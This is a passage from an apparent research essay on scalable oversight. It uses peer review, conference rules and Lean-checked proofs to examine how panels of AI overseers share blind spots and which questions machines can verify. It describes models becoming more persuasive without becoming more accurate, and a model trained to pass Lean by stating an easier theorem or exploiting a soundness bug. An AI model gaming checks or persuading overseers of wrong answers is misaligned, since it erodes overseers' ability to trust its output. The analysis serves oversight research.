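This sevenfold difference is partly due to the AI reviewers' shorter lists. They made 4.2 criticisms each on average, so two lists produce about 18 pairs of criticisms. If each criticism on one list matched exactly one on the other, only 24% of those pairs would match, compared with 11% for two human referees with 8.8 criticisms each. Roughly, then, two AI reviewers shared up to nine tenths of their points and two human referees about a quarter, so the difference is closer to threefold. That is still large, especially as the three models came from different companies.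 Copies of one model would probably overlap even more.

Reviewers can raise the same objections without missing the same faults, however. If a paper has four glaring faults, good reviewers should all point out all four. A panel of copies is dangerous if its members overlook the same faults, and Kim and colleagues' figures also allow a rough estimate of these shared misses.

On average, a single AI reviewer missed 63.7% of the human referees' criticisms that the scientists considered correct, significant and well supported. These criticisms are treated here as the faults a reviewer should find. If the three AI reviewers had missed faults independently, all three would have missed the same 26% (0.637³).

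| Panel of three AI reviewers | Faults that all three miss |
|---|---|
| Independent misses | 26% |
| Measured | 41% |
| Identical misses | 64% |

The three models together found about as many faults as two independent reviewers would have. Adding more models might not help much. Suppose that some faults are missed by every AI reviewer, and that each reviewer has the same independent chance of finding any other fault. To fit the measured figures, the faults that they all miss would have to be about 35% of the total. A panel of ten AI reviewers would then miss about 35% of the faults, whereas ten independent reviewers would miss about 1%.

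The true share of blind spots is probably lower, because the limit of five criticisms forced the AI reviewers to leave things out. On a benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from the same papers, GPT-5.4 matched 27% of the human referees' good criticisms when it could make five, and 42% when it could make fifteen. Some faults are also hard for everyone to spot, and Kim and colleagues give no comparable figure for a panel of human referees. But a panel of copies would be less varied than these three models, so the estimate may be too low for copies.

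Treating agreement among AI overseers as confirmation is therefore risky. The panels in this study lost little variety, though, when an AI reviewer replaced one human referee. An AI reviewer and a human referee made the same point in 5.1% of pairs, close to the rate for two human referees. A developer could therefore mix people and several kinds of model at important nodes.

### Conferences that test their authors

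Conferences are also becoming less willing to take authors on trust. STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, says in *Explaining the New Policies* that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding them. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665.

Each author may now submit at most five papers, under their own name, and STOC posts every submission publicly. Authors must also send a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them, visible on screen, explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. STOC calls the rules experiments and won't announce its decisions until February 2027,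 so we don't yet know how well the rules work.

The machine-learning conference ICLR has limited authors to twenty papers each for 2027, and to one if they have never published at a major conference in the field. Baumann and colleagues report that ICML, another machine-learning conference, used watermarked papers in 2026 to catch referees who used AI after agreeing not to. ICML flagged about 1% of all reviews and rejected 497 papers as a result.

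A limit on submissions would help in an amplification scheme, since the chance of fooling an overseer grows with the number of tries. But training needs a great many tries, so a developer can't limit them nearly as tightly as a conference can.

The video would be much less useful to an overseer. A person who can explain a proof for twenty minutes probably understands it, because bluffing for that long is difficult. A language model can explain a wrong answer fluently, and the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment became more convincing without becoming more accurate. If an overseer asked a model to explain its answer, the explanation might only make a wrong answer more persuasive.

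### Proofs that a machine has checked

Mathematicians can avoid the problem of trust by writing a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Until recently this took too much work for most papers. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that AI now lets mathematicians check their own papers this way, and gives instructions for anyone who subscribes to a leading model.

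On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, Retraction Watch, 2026). The error was in one manuscript and invalidated a construction that the other two depended on. Errors can spread through an amplification tree in the same way when a node builds on an assistant's answer without checking it.

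About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn ones did, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the mathematics blog Xena. Lean catches mistakes such as a sign error that breaks an argument, whether or not the author is honest and however persuasively the paper is written. The referee then only has to check that the theorem in the code is the one in the paper, instead of checking the proof itself.

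In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon, Xena counted 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code and found that in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the same paper, so the code doesn't establish the conjecture. OpenAI had said only that the code accompanied the papers, but a reader who took this to mean that Lean had checked the main result would be wrong about one time in eight.

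Lean may also check a paper's central result but not its other claims. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere also has its smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also state that infinitely many counterexamples exist.

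A model trained to get proofs past Lean could succeed without proving the intended theorem, either by stating an easier theorem that looks like the hard one or by exploiting a bug in Lean. Xena mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let a checker accept an invalid proof. Once someone finds a bug, developers can fix it for everyone, which is much harder to do with a person's blind spot. Catching a misleading theorem statement still takes a careful reader, but there is far less to check than in a whole proof.

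### Which questions an overseer could hand over

Few of a referee's questions have answers that can be checked so firmly. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, sorted ten common criteria by whether a reliable answer exists when editors make their decision. Only one, the completeness of reporting, mostly has such an answer. For five others, including technical correctness and reproducibility, the evidence is limited. For novelty, significance, clarity and fit with the journal, they think no reliable answer exists at that point. Lean makes mathematical correctness much easier to establish, but it doesn't help referees judge the last four.

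An overseer's questions vary just as much.

| Question for an overseer | What a machine can check | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Does this argument prove this theorem? | Every step, in Lean | Whether the formal theorem is the intended one |
| Does this program work? | Whether it passes given tests or meets a formal specification | Whether those cover everything that matters |
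| Did the experiment give this result? | Whether the logged data and code reproduce it | Whether the logs are genuine and the experiment was a fair test |
| Which transit plan costs less over thirty years? | The arithmetic | Whether the cost estimates are realistic |
| Are the extra trips worth the extra money? | Almost nothing | Nearly the whole question |

The second row shows that a check can be perfectly reliable and still too narrow, like the two simple tests in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

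Amplification trees do have an advantage here, because they divide questions into parts, some of which may be checkable even when the whole is not. A node could send every calculation and formal proof to a machine. Those steps would no longer depend on the overseer's judgement, so a prejudice shared by every copy couldn't affect them. But in a task such as designing a transit system, much of the work consists of forecasts and value judgements, which overseers would still have to assess by reading other nodes' reports.
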